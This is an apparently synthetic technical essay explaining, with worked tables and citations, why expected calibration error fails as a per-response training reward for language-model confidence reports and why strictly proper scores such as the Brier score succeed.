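# Why Calibration Error Cannot Serve as a Reward for Individual Confidence Reports

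## Compute the calibration error and state what the reward must do

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a forecaster's stated probabilities are from the frequencies with which the forecast events occur. Machine-learning researchers apply it to language models, which can answer a question and also state how likely the answer is to be correct. These models tend to overstate that likelihood. To correct this through training, a developer needs a reward, which is a number assigned to each response so that training makes responses with higher numbers more likely. ECE can't serve as that reward because it describes a set of predictions, and each response needs its own reward.

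A model receives a question, writes an answer and adds a number c between 0 and 1, called its *report*. Somebody checks the answer, and the *outcome* y is 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. The report's *signed gap* is c − y, so a report of 0.8 has a gap of −0.2 on a correct answer and +0.8 on a wrong one. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) defines the quantity a report should express as the probability that the answer is correct given the question and the response. The paper distinguishes this probability from scores that are merely correlated with correctness, such as the amount of disagreement among several sampled responses. Both are good enough for withholding doubtful answers, but a user can also use a probability to calculate expected gains and losses.

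Some uses of a confidence report depend on its actual value, not just on how it ranks answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) studies models that grade unfinished reasoning, and uses the grade to decide how many attempts at a problem to sample. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, give a chance of at least C that one or more is correct. When C is 0.95, this is five attempts if p is 0.5 and two if p is 0.9. If a grader returns 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5, the system makes only two attempts, and both fail a quarter of the time. The grader could still rank the attempts perfectly, because any increasing transformation of the true probabilities preserves their order.

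### The error of ten reports

Calibration is the property that such a grader lacks. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the classic description: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30 percent, 30 percent occur in the long run. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it in terms of a classifier's own predictions. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right, and the same has to hold at every other level. Nobody can check this condition directly on real data, because confidence is a continuous quantity and a finite sample may contain only one report at exactly 0.83. The usual remedy is to pool reports into *bins*, ranges of confidence values, and to compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. ECE is the average of those differences, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

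ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × | accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin |

Here n is the number of reports in the bin and N is the number in the whole set. The example calculation uses ten invented reports, split into a lower bin for confidences up to and including 0.5 and an upper bin for confidences above 0.5.

| Report | Bin | Confidence c | Outcome y | Signed gap c − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
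| 1 | lower | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 2 | lower | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 |
| 3 | lower | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 4 | lower | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 5 | upper | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 6 | upper | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 7 | upper | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 8 | upper | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 9 | upper | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 10 | upper | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |

The four reports in the lower bin average 0.3, and two of the answers are correct, so accuracy is 0.5 and the difference is 0.2. In the upper bin, mean confidence is 0.8 and accuracy is again 0.5, so the difference is 0.3. The model was underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper bin. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.26.

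A second way of writing the formula is more useful for everything that follows. Mean confidence in a bin is the sum of its c values divided by n, and accuracy is the sum of its y values divided by n. Their difference is therefore the sum of the signed gaps divided by n. The weight n/N multiplies this, n cancels, and what remains is

ECE = (1/N) × sum over bins of | total signed gap in the bin |

In the table, the lower bin's gaps add to −0.8 and the upper bin's to +1.8, so the error is (0.8 + 1.8)/10 = 0.26, as before. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, write one of their measures the same way, using two bins and averaging over all positions of the boundary between them.

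In the signed-gap form, positive and negative gaps within a bin cancel before the absolute value is taken, but gaps in different bins cannot cancel. With all ten reports in a single bin, the total gap is +1.0 and the error drops to 0.10. With ten bins of width 0.1, the error rises to 0.36. The reports and outcomes are the same in all three calculations. Splitting a bin can raise the error or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, so two ECE values are comparable only if they were computed with the same bins.

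The measure has a fairly long history, mostly outside machine learning. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the comparison of forecasts with frequencies, and Guo and colleagues trace the reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, to DeGroot and Fienberg's work of 1983. Hartline and colleagues credit ECE itself to Foster and Vohra in 1997. That definition uses the true frequency of the event at each stated value, so it needs no bins. The binned form came with classifiers. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) contains a version with ten bins, and Guo and colleagues, who took the formula from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, made it their main measure in a study of image and text classifiers. In the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the E stands for "estimated" because people compute the quantity from a sample. That is a fair point, but "expected" is still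 the usual word.

### A score that one report can have

Forecasters have an older tool, the scoring rule, which takes one forecast and one outcome and returns a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat that number as the forecaster's reward. A rule is *proper* if quoting the probability she believes maximizes her expected reward, and *strictly proper* if every other quote gives a lower expected reward. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952.

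The best-known example is the *Brier score*, which Brier proposed in 1950. For one report it is the squared signed gap, (c − y)². It is a loss, so lower is better. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.7 of being correct. With probability 0.7 the loss is (1 − c)², and with probability 0.3 it is c². An honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A report of 1 has a loss of 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so its expected loss is 0.30. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calculates the expected loss for reports of 0.9 and 0.5 at the same probability. Both come to 0.25, so exaggerating by 0.2 increases the expected loss by the same amount as hedging by 0.2.

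That symmetry is general. Write p for the true probability and multiply out the expected loss, and it becomes

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The report has no influence on the first term, which is the uncertainty in the outcome itself. The second term is the squared distance between the report and the truth, and it is zero only at c = p. That proves strict propriety for every p at once, and it gives the price of any misreport: 0.09 for claiming certainty at 0.7, 0.04 for claiming 0.9, and only 0.0025 for claiming 0.75. (In Gneiting and Raftery's notation the score is a reward with a minus sign and sums over both possible outcomes, so their values for a yes-or-no event are twice as large.)

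The word "strictly" matters in the definition. Consider a rule that gives a reward of 1 if the report falls on the right side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At a true probability of 0.7, every report above 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.7, so reporting 0.51 or 0.99 does as well as honestly reporting 0.7. Accuracy works this way. Roitman says it is not a proper scoring rule, but by Gneiting and Raftery's definition it is proper, though not strictly proper. The difference hardly matters for a training reward, since a rule that rewards all these reports equally cannot teach a model which one to give.

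Unlike ECE, the Brier score gives each report in the table its own loss. Report 9, a 0.9 on a correct answer, has a loss of 0.01, and report 10, a 0.9 on a wrong answer, has a loss of 0.81. The ten losses average 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 that ten reports of 0.5 would have averaged whatever the outcomes. Because five of the ten answers were correct, ten reports of 0.5 would also have had an ECE of zero.

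### Zero error without telling the questions apart

The last figure is not specific to this table. Suppose a model faces equal numbers of easy and hard questions, answers them correctly with probability 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, and has enough internal information to tell the two kinds apart. An honest model reports 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.1 on the hard ones. A constant model reports 0.5 on everything. A timid model reports 0.8 and 0.2, which are on the right side of 0.5 but too close to it. The values below are *population* values, the ones an unlimited supply of questions would give, because a finite batch adds sampling error. They assume that the high and low reports fall in separate bins.

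| Way of reporting | ECE | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Honest: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Timid: 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The constant model has an ECE of zero because it always reports 0.5 and half of its answers are correct. The honest model also has an ECE of zero because its report for each of the two groups matches the fraction of correct answers in that group. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 on the easy questions and, by symmetry, the same on the hard ones. Reporting 0.5 moves every report 0.4 away from the true frequency, which adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the Brier score.

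ECE ranks the timid model last of the three, behind even the constant model, which reports the same confidence for every question. Yet the timid model's reports sort good answers from bad ones as well as the honest model's do, and each is wrong by only 0.1. The Brier score puts the timid model slightly behind the honest model and far ahead of the constant one. Someone who wants to publish only answers with confidence above 0.7 would get the easy half of the questions from either the honest or the timid model, with nine in ten answers correct, but would get no answers from the constant model.

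Hartline and colleagues call it well known that calibration is a poor measure of accuracy, citing DeGroot and Fienberg. Mbacke and colleagues note that a classifier which always returns the overall share of positive cases, the *base rate*, is perfectly calibrated. Park and colleagues make the same criticism of binned measures, on which a predictor that has collapsed to the data set's average gets a perfect score. As Foster and Hart (2026) recount in *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can produce a sequence of forecasts whose calibration error is guaranteed to shrink to zero whatever the outcomes, so a procedure with no knowledge of the subject can achieve long-run calibration.

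A defender of ECE can correctly reply that the constant model does not mislead anyone. Half the answers are right when it reports 0.5, so a user who relies on that number will make no systematic mistake. This is why calibration is worth having. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible, subject to calibration. The constant model is calibrated, but it reports 0.5 for every answer, which is the least sharp forecast possible.

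Park and colleagues also point out a weakness of the Brier score, which is usually above zero even under perfect calibration. The score is the sum of a calibration term and a term that reflects how well the reports separate the questions, and the total doesn't show which term is large. The timid model's 0.10 could also come from an honest model whose answers are correct 89 percent of the time on one kind of question and 11 percent on the other. Checking whether the stated numbers can be taken at face value still requires ECE or something like it.

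### What a training reward has to satisfy

Reinforcement learning trains a model on *episodes*, each consisting of one sampled response and the reward it receives. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with higher rewards become more frequent. A reward for confidence must therefore meet two requirements.

The reward must be computable for a single report from c and y alone. If the reward for a 0.9 depends on what the model reported on forty other questions, then the update to this response partly reflects reports it did not influence, and an honest 0.9 can lose reward because other reports happened to be bad.

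Honesty must also be the best reply, the game-theory term for the choice that earns the highest payoff given everyone else's choices. For every true probability p, and whatever the other reports in the batch are, the expected reward must be strictly higher at c = p than at any other c.

The negative Brier score, −(c − y)², meets both requirements. It uses one report and one outcome, and the expansion above shows that its expected value is highest only when the report equals the true probability. ECE meets neither requirement. It is computed from bins of reports, so it doesn't score a single report. Even with unlimited data, the honest model and the constant model both have an ECE of zero, so honesty is at most one of several optimal choices. However, the signed-gap form of ECE contains a sum over individual reports, which suggests repairing it by giving each report its own share of the total.

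## Work out what one report adds to the error

Dividing the calibration error among individual reports would require a score s(c, y) that depends only on one report and its outcome, and that sums to N × ECE over any set of N reports. No such score exists, as two reports of 0.5 show. If both answers are right, each signed gap c − y is −0.5, the total is −1, and N × ECE is 1. The two reports are identical in confidence and outcome, so each must score 0.5. If both answers are wrong, the gaps add to +1 and N × ECE is again 1, so a wrong answer at 0.5 must also score 0.5. But if one answer is right and the other wrong, the gaps cancel and N × ECE is 0, while the two scores still add to 1.

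Changing the bins does not help, because equal reports share a bin under every scheme. Nor does it help to require only that the summed scores put sets of the same size in the same order as ECE does. The pair with two right answers and the pair with two wrong ones have equal errors, so s(0.5, 1) must equal s(0.5, 0). The mixed pair then gets the same sum, although its ECE is 0 and theirs is 0.5. Matching the error only on average also fails, because the error depends on whether the two outcomes agree, which cannot be determined from one outcome. If each answer is right with probability p, the expected value of N × ECE for the pair is the probability that the outcomes agree, p² + (1 − p)². This is quadratic in p, while the expected sum of two separate scores is linear in p.

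### The effect on a bin

What does exist for every report is the change it makes to its bin. Let S be the total signed gap of the other reports in the bin. Without this report the bin contributes |S|/N to the error, and with it |S + c − y|/N. Keeping N the same in both cases, the report's marginal effect is

(|S + c − y| − |S|) / N

A signed gap never exceeds 1 in size, so if |S| is at least 1, one report cannot reverse the sign of the total, and the absolute values drop out. The report's effect is (c − y)/N if S is positive, meaning that the other reports are overconfident, and −(c − y)/N if S is negative. The effect is linear in c, and only the sign of S determines whether a higher report raises or lowers the error. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) derives the same dependence for classifiers whose confidence grows during training. This growth increases the contribution of an overconfident bin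 if the bin's accuracy and membership stay the same, but it can narrow the gap in an underconfident bin.

If S is exactly 0, the effect is |c − y|/N. The table gives the expected effect, multiplied by N, for a model whose answer is right with probability 0.9. A negative number means the report reduces the expected error.

| Other reports in the bin | Report 0.6 | Report 0.9 | Report 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
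| Overconfident, S ≥ 1 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Balanced, S = 0 | +0.42 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| Underconfident, S ≤ −1 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |

The honest report does not have the lowest number in any row. With bins of width 0.1, reports of 0.6 and 0.9 also fall in different bins, so a model can choose which other reports its own is grouped with by changing the confidence it reports. Suppose the bin around 0.9 is balanced and the bin around 0.6 is clearly overconfident. Honestly reporting 0.9 adds an expected 0.18/N to the error, while falsely reporting 0.6 removes an expected 0.3/N. The honest report has the better expected Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.18 for the false one.

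When S is between 0 and 1 and the answer is more likely right than wrong, the report that minimizes the expected error is 1 − S, provided that this value lies in the same bin. With S = 0.3, the best report is 0.7, because a right answer then brings the total to zero. This is the best report whether the answer's probability of being right is 0.6 or 0.99.

### Wrong answers that lower the error

In an underconfident bin, accuracy is higher than average confidence, so a wrong answer can bring the two closer together. Report 3 in the table of ten gave a confidence of 0.3 for a wrong answer. The other three reports in the lower bin have a total gap S of −1.1, and report 3 brings the total to −0.8, which reduces the ECE from 0.29 to 0.26. If the answer had been right, the total would have been −1.8 and the ECE 0.36. When S is −1 or lower, N × ECE is exactly 1 lower after a wrong answer than after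 a right one at the same confidence. A reward equal to the reduction in ECE would therefore be higher for the wrong answer.

In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in the choice of answer. A classifier can pick a label with a probability of 0.5 or one with a probability of only 0.1, and state its confidence accurately either way. The worse label has the lower expected squared calibration error over n samples, 0.09/n against 0.25/n, because it is easier to predict whether a very unlikely answer is right. The Brier score shares this weakness, since an honest report has an expected loss of p(1 − p). Lu and colleagues repair their measure by adding a small penalty for each wrong label. A model trained on any confidence score needs a separate reward for being right.

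A report's position relative to a bin boundary can matter more than its value. Report 5 was a 0.6 on a wrong answer. Lowering it to 0.51 reduces the ECE only from 0.26 to 0.251. Lowering it further to 0.50 moves it from the overconfident upper bin to the underconfident lower one, and the ECE falls to 0.15. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this sensitivity to a single confidence value among the drawbacks of ECE.

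Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, constructed a case in which a forecaster uses such offsets to reduce her error to zero. Outcomes come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. The honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so the ECE is about 4/300, or 0.013. A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 on the coin. If it comes up 1, the gap is −0.5, and she reports 0.5 again on the certain 0, which adds +0.5. If it comes up 0, the gap is +0.5, and she reports 0.5 on the certain 1, which adds −0.5. The gaps in each block sum to zero, so her ECE is zero, although in each block she misreports an outcome she knew for certain. Her Brier score is twice that of the honest forecaster.

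A better calibration measure would not remove this temptation completely. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved that when a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next report, no measure can make honesty exactly optimal while also giving calibrated forecasts an error that vanishes with more data and keeping the error of miscalibrated forecasts away from zero. In their proof, a false report after an unlucky run of outcomes makes the record look better calibrated than a true one would. The unavoidable gain from false reporting can be very small, since such a run may be exponentially rare.

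### Dividing the total after the fact

The impossibility proof rules out shares that depend on c and y alone, but once all the outcomes are in, an evaluator can divide the error in several ways. The simplest is to multiply each signed gap by the sign of its bin's total, so that the shares add up to exactly N × ECE. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the counterpart for an infinite population, where ECE is the largest average gap obtainable by multiplying the gaps at each confidence level by a weight between −1 and 1. The best weight is the sign of the average gap at that level, and this sign depends on all the reports at that level.

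*Leave-one-out* shares are the marginal effects derived above. Each share measures how much a report raises or lowers the error, but the shares need not add up to the total error. For the mixed pair at 0.5, removing either report leaves a total gap of size 0.5, so each report has a share of −0.5. The shares sum to −1, while the total error is 0.

The *Shapley value*, which Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the winnings of a group of cooperating players into shares that add up to the total. A player's share is the change in winnings when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes this as the only division that satisfies a short list of desirable properties, such as equal shares for players who contribute equally to every group. Adding up to the total is also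 one of these properties, and *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) relies on it to apportion a classifier's training error among the input features.

For calibration, the players are the reports, and the amount to divide is N × ECE. The table shows the calculation for the four reports in the lower bin, with Shapley shares rounded, then repeats it with the answer for report 2 changed to wrong.

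| Report | Signed gap | Leave-one-out share | Shapley share | Signed gap, report 2 wrong | Leave-one-out share | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.07 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 2 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.53 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.10 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.43 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Amount to divide | | 0.8 | 0.8 | | 0.2 | 0.2 |

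Reports 1, 3 and 4 each have the same confidence and outcome in both halves of the table, yet all of their shares change sign. Report 4, a right answer given with confidence 0.4, has the second-largest share of the error in one case and reduces the error in the other. The Shapley shares add up to the total error in both cases. The leave-one-out shares add up to 0.8 in the first case and to −0.2 in the second, where the true total is 0.2. Shapley shares are fair given the other reports, but a reward for honesty must not depend on those reports.

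Reinforcement learning already has methods for this kind of credit. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) train language models on objectives that score a whole set of responses to one prompt, for example for being both correct and varied. They sample several responses, score many subsets of them, and credit each response with the average advantage of the subsets that contain it. They prove that this training signal is, up to scale, an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the set objective. *SPIRAL* (2026) uses the same rule to train models to search and combine answers. Both papers exclude leave-one-out credit because all members of a set are supposed to share one signal.

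An unbiased estimate is valuable when the set objective is the right one. For calibration error, it would train a model to minimize the ECE of a batch, which the constant report already does well. Orney and colleagues also point out that averaging over everything the other responses might have been converts any set objective into a reward for a single response. The resulting reward depends on the policy, the model's current way of responding. A 0.9 on a right answer would earn one reward while the model is generally overconfident and a different one after training has made it cautious. Any scheme that splits the error by episode has to deal with this dependence.

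### Whether a very large set removes the problem

The examples so far have small bins, where one outcome can easily change the sign of the total gap. In a set of 100,000 reports, one outcome will hardly ever do so. Suppose 1,000 other reports in a bin are overconfident by 0.05 on average. Their total gap is around +50, with a standard deviation of at most 16, so the sign is practically certain. Each report's share is then c − y and no longer depends on any other particular report in the bin.

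That is true, but it makes the reward predictable without encouraging honest reports. The expected share is c − p, which falls as c falls, so the best report is the lowest one still in the bin. The model can respond to this incentive without knowing S, because training favours lower reports in a bin that stays overconfident from batch to batch.

Calibration error pushes every report in a bin in the same direction by the same amount, so lowering an overconfident bin, as a developer would want, helps on average but can make individual reports worse. Take twenty reports of 0.9 in the upper of two bins, ten on answers that are right with probability 0.9 and ten on answers that are right with probability 0.5. On average 14 answers are right, and the total gap is +4. If all twenty reports come down to 0.7, the expected total gap is zero and the systematic pressure stops. The mean Brier score improves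 from 0.25 to 0.21, but honest reports would have scored 0.17. The ten reports that were honest at the start are now 0.2 too low, the other ten are 0.2 too high, and the calibration error provides no reason to separate them. The direction of the push also depends on which questions are in the set, since enough easy ones can turn an overconfident bin into an underconfident one.

The reply does hold in one situation, when all the other reports are already honest. Then S is pure sampling noise, positive about as often as negative, and the linear effects cancel on average. What remains can be worked out by treating S as normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. For a large bin, the expected effect of one report is approximately

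0.4 × (c − y)² / σ, divided by N

This is the Brier score multiplied by a constant, so honesty is the best reply within a large bin of honest reports. The incentive weakens as the bin grows, because σ grows with the square root of the number of reports.

The constant still differs from bin to bin, so a model can gain by lying. Suppose its answer has a probability of 0.9 of being correct, and 100 honest reports are already in the bin around 0.9. Each has a variance of 0.09, so σ is 3, and an honest 0.9 adds an expected 0.012/N to the error. If 400 honest reports are in the bin around 0.6, σ is 9.8, and a false 0.6 adds only 0.007/N. The false report has twice the expected squared gap, but σ is more than three times as large in its bin. In this example, the false report adds less expected error whenever the bin around 0.6 holds more than one and a half times as many reports as the bin around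 0.9.

In the extreme case, this means putting every report in one bin. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all reports with their average never increases the calibration error, for any outcomes and any number of samples, because the sum of the gaps stays the same and they can all cancel in one bin. Lu and colleagues compare the errors of two predictors on n samples whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With m bins, an honest predictor has an error of order √(m/n), while a predictor that always reports 0.5 has an error of order 1/√n. With ten bins, the honest predictor's error is about 0.10 for 100 samples and 0.010 for 10,000, while the constant predictor's is about 0.033 and 0.0033. Both errors shrink as the number of samples grows, but the honest predictor's stays about three times as large.

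Both groups show that squaring each bin's total gap, instead of taking its absolute value, and dividing the sum by N² removes this advantage. One report then changes its bin's squared total by 2S(c − y) + (c − y)². If the other reports are honest and the outcomes are independent, S averages zero in every bin, so the first term averages zero and the second is the Brier score, for bins of any size. If the others are not honest, S does not average zero, and the report with the lowest expected error is p − S. With p = 0.9 and S = 0.2 in the upper bin, that is 0.7.

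## Check a reward that splits the error by episode

Every way of dividing the calibration error among episodes after the fact gives rewards that depend on S, the total signed gap of the other reports in the bin. A developer can remove S by ignoring the bin total and basing each episode's reward on the distance between its own confidence and some target. Researchers have trained models on several rewards of this kind. To check one, a developer can compute the expected reward for every possible report c on an answer with probability p of being right, and see whether it is highest at c = p.

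### The size of the gap

The simplest such reward is −|c − y|, the negative of the signed gap's size. It splits the calibration error that results when every report has its own bin and no gaps can cancel. For the ten reports in the example table, that error is 0.46, compared with 0.26 for two bins. The reward can be computed from only one c and one y.

A right answer costs the model 1 − c and a wrong one costs c, so the expected reward is

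−p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = −p + (2p − 1)c

At p = 0.7 this is −0.7 + 0.4c, so the honest report of 0.7 earns −0.42 and a report of 1 earns −0.30. The expression is linear in c, so its highest value is at one end of the range. The best report is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below it. At exactly 0.5, all reports earn the same.

The Brier score avoids this because it squares the gap. Expected squared distance from a random quantity is smallest at the quantity's mean, and the mean of y is p. Expected absolute distance is smallest at the median, which for a yes-or-no outcome is whichever result is more likely.

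Training on −|c − y| can make an honest model miscalibrated. The honest model with reports of 0.9 and 0.1 has an ECE of zero and an average absolute gap of 0.18. If it rounds its reports to 1 and 0, the average gap falls to 0.10, so the reward improves while ECE rises to 0.10.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses the logarithm instead, with a reward of log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The slope of the expected reward is then p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = p. For the absolute gap the slope is 2p − 1, which doesn't depend on c, so the push towards 0 or 1 doesn't stop at any report in between. *LoVeC* (2025), a method for attaching confidence to the statements in a long answer, also uses a logarithmic reward, but justifies it by saying that it punishes miscalibration harder than linear and quadratic losses do. A harsher penalty doesn't by itself make honest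 reports optimal. Multiplying the linear reward by ten leaves the best report at 0 or 1, while under the quadratic reward the best report is c = p at any scale.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a general test for rewards that pay f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. Honesty can be the best reply at every p only if the slopes of the two functions satisfy

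c × f′(c) = −(1 − c) × g′(c)

for every c between 0 and 1. At an honest report, what a slightly higher c gains on right answers must equal what it loses on wrong ones. With the negative Brier score, both sides are 2c(1 − c). With the absolute gap, the left side is c and the right side is 1 − c, and the two agree only at 0.5.

### Bonuses in proportion to confidence

Some developers reward confidence directly, with a bonus that grows with c when the answer is right and a penalty that grows with c when it is wrong. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, do this for a model of three billion parameters that checks whether a source document supports a claim. The model writes out the matching passages, its reasoning, a verdict and a confidence. Most of the reward is for the quality of the first parts. A calibration term adds 0.15c if the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10c if it is wrong,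 so its expected value is

0.15pc − 0.10(1 − p)c = (0.25p − 0.10)c

The bracket is positive when p is above 0.4, so the best report is 1. When p is below 0.4, the best report is 0. A verdict with a 0.45 probability of being right is more likely wrong than right, but it earns the most when the model reports 1.

Yuan and colleagues justify the unequal rates by safety, arguing that in critical uses an overconfident error does more harm than a confident right answer does good. By that argument, the higher rate should apply to wrong answers, but the reward applies it to right ones. Swapping the two rates would raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6. In general, a bonus of a × c and a penalty of b × c put the threshold at b/(a + b), so tuning the rates only changes where the report jumps from 0 to 1.

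The calibration term is small, at most 0.15 in a total of up to 1.28, so training may not have pushed the reports all the way. Two of the trained model's outputs shown in the paper have confidences of 0.85 and 0.92. Before reinforcement learning, the model's confidence on the claim that later got 0.92 was 0.7. This single comparison is weak evidence, and the results tables don't measure calibration. They cover only the verdicts (F1 rose from 64.9 to 69.0), the quality of the matched passages and the output format.

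Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, train a model that answers questions about images with the symmetric version, +c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. They calculate c from the probabilities of the output tokens instead of having the model state it. The reward equals −|c − y| plus one point for being right. The extra point doesn't depend on c, so the best c is again 1 when the probability of being right is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. Du and colleagues want the model to be confident when it is correct and unconfident when it is wrong. Their reward suits that aim fairly well, but the aim only requires sorting answers into two groups, which leaves no use for a confidence of 0.7.

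Saadat and Nemzer (2026) use the same formula as a test score in *Certainty robustness*. They asked four models 200 questions in reasoning and mathematics, and then asked for a confidence x between 1 and 100. A model gains x points if its answer was right and loses x points if it was wrong. Saadat and Nemzer call the total a calibration score and read a positive value as a sign of good calibration. The last column of the table gives the score each model would have had if it had always reported a confidence of 100.

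| Model | Right answers out of 200 | Calibration score | Score for always answering 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | +13,795 | +13,800 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | +8,543 | +6,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | +7,876 | +6,200 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | −1,785 | −5,400 |

Gemini 3 Pro comes out as by far the best calibrated, with a score five points lower than it would have received by reporting 100 on every question. Its confidences may well have been informative, but this score can't show whether they were. If it had reported its true accuracy of 84.5 percent on every question, it would have been calibrated on average but would have scored only about 11,660. The other three models scored higher than they would have by always reporting 100, so they must have been less confident on at least some of their wrong answers.

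### The accuracy of the bin

A single outcome is a crude target because it is always 0 or 1. The natural replacement is the accuracy a of the report's bin, which is the share of right answers among all the reports in that bin. The reward is then −|c − a|, where c is the reported confidence. If all the reports within each bin have the same confidence, the rewards add up to −N × ECE, where N is the number of reports.

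In a large bin, however, the reward hardly depends on whether any one answer was right. In a bin of 100 reports, one outcome changes the bin's accuracy a by 0.01. Suppose the bin already holds 99 honest reports of 0.9, and the model adds a 0.9 for an answer whose true probability is 0.1. The bin's expected accuracy falls from 0.900 to 0.892. The average distance between a and 0.9 is about 0.024 from sampling noise alone, and the false report raises it to 0.025. The false report therefore lowers the expected reward by less than 0.001. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.1 for the same answer would lower it by 0.64.

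A false report can even get a higher expected reward than an honest one, because the chance gap between confidence and accuracy tends to be smaller in bins with more reports. With 100 honest reports around 0.1 and 400 around 0.9, an honest 0.1 has an expected reward of about −0.024, while a false 0.9 has about −0.012.

Putting every report in the same bin is a stable solution under this reward. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are right and the model reports 0.5 for all of them. The bin's accuracy is within about 0.013 of 0.5 on average, so each episode earns close to the maximum of zero. If one episode instead honestly reports 0.9 for an answer with that probability of being right, it is alone in its bin. The bin's accuracy is then that episode's own outcome, and the episode's expected reward is −0.18. Even the best lone report, which is 1, earns only −0.10 on average. Unless an answer is practically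 certain, an episode earns more by staying in the shared bin, so training will make honest reports even rarer. Like ECE, this reward therefore doesn't rule out a constant report at the base rate.

*SAVOR* (2026), a training method for models that answer questions about images, comes close to this reward. It sorts the responses to one prompt into buckets by confidence and compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bucket to set a bonus for the group. Each response also gets its own Brier penalty, and this penalty, not the bonus, gives an honest report a higher reward than a false one. In the paper's ablations, removing either part visibly worsened calibration but hardly changed accuracy.

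### A target from the rollout group

A group of responses to one question is a safer source for a target than a bin, because a model can choose its bin by changing its report but can't choose which question it is asked. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, already samples such groups, called rollout groups, and scores each response relative to the others in its group.

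Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, build their reward on this. In their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the reward for a confidence is −|c − T|, and the target T is

T = λ × (accuracy of the rollout group) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this response is right, 0 if it is wrong)

They set the weight λ to 0.5. If six of eight responses are right, the group's accuracy is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one.

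The group's accuracy is a much steadier estimate of p than a single outcome. For a group of G responses its variance is p(1 − p)/G, so at p = 0.7 its standard deviation is 0.16 in a group of eight, against 0.46 for a single outcome. Ma and colleagues also prove that it steadies the training signal, which for an absolute distance is a push of fixed size, upward if the target is above the report and downward if it is below. They find that this push has variance 4p(1 − p) with single outcomes and zero with the group's accuracy, but the zero depends on treating the group's accuracy as exactly p, which it isn't in a group of eight. For a report of 0.95 at p = 0.7, using the group's accuracy cuts the variance from 0.84 to 0.22. For an honest report of 0.7, it raises the variance from 0.84 to 0.99, because the group's accuracy falls above 0.7 about as often as below. The group's accuracy therefore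 steadies the signal for the badly overconfident reports that most models start with, but not for reports near p.

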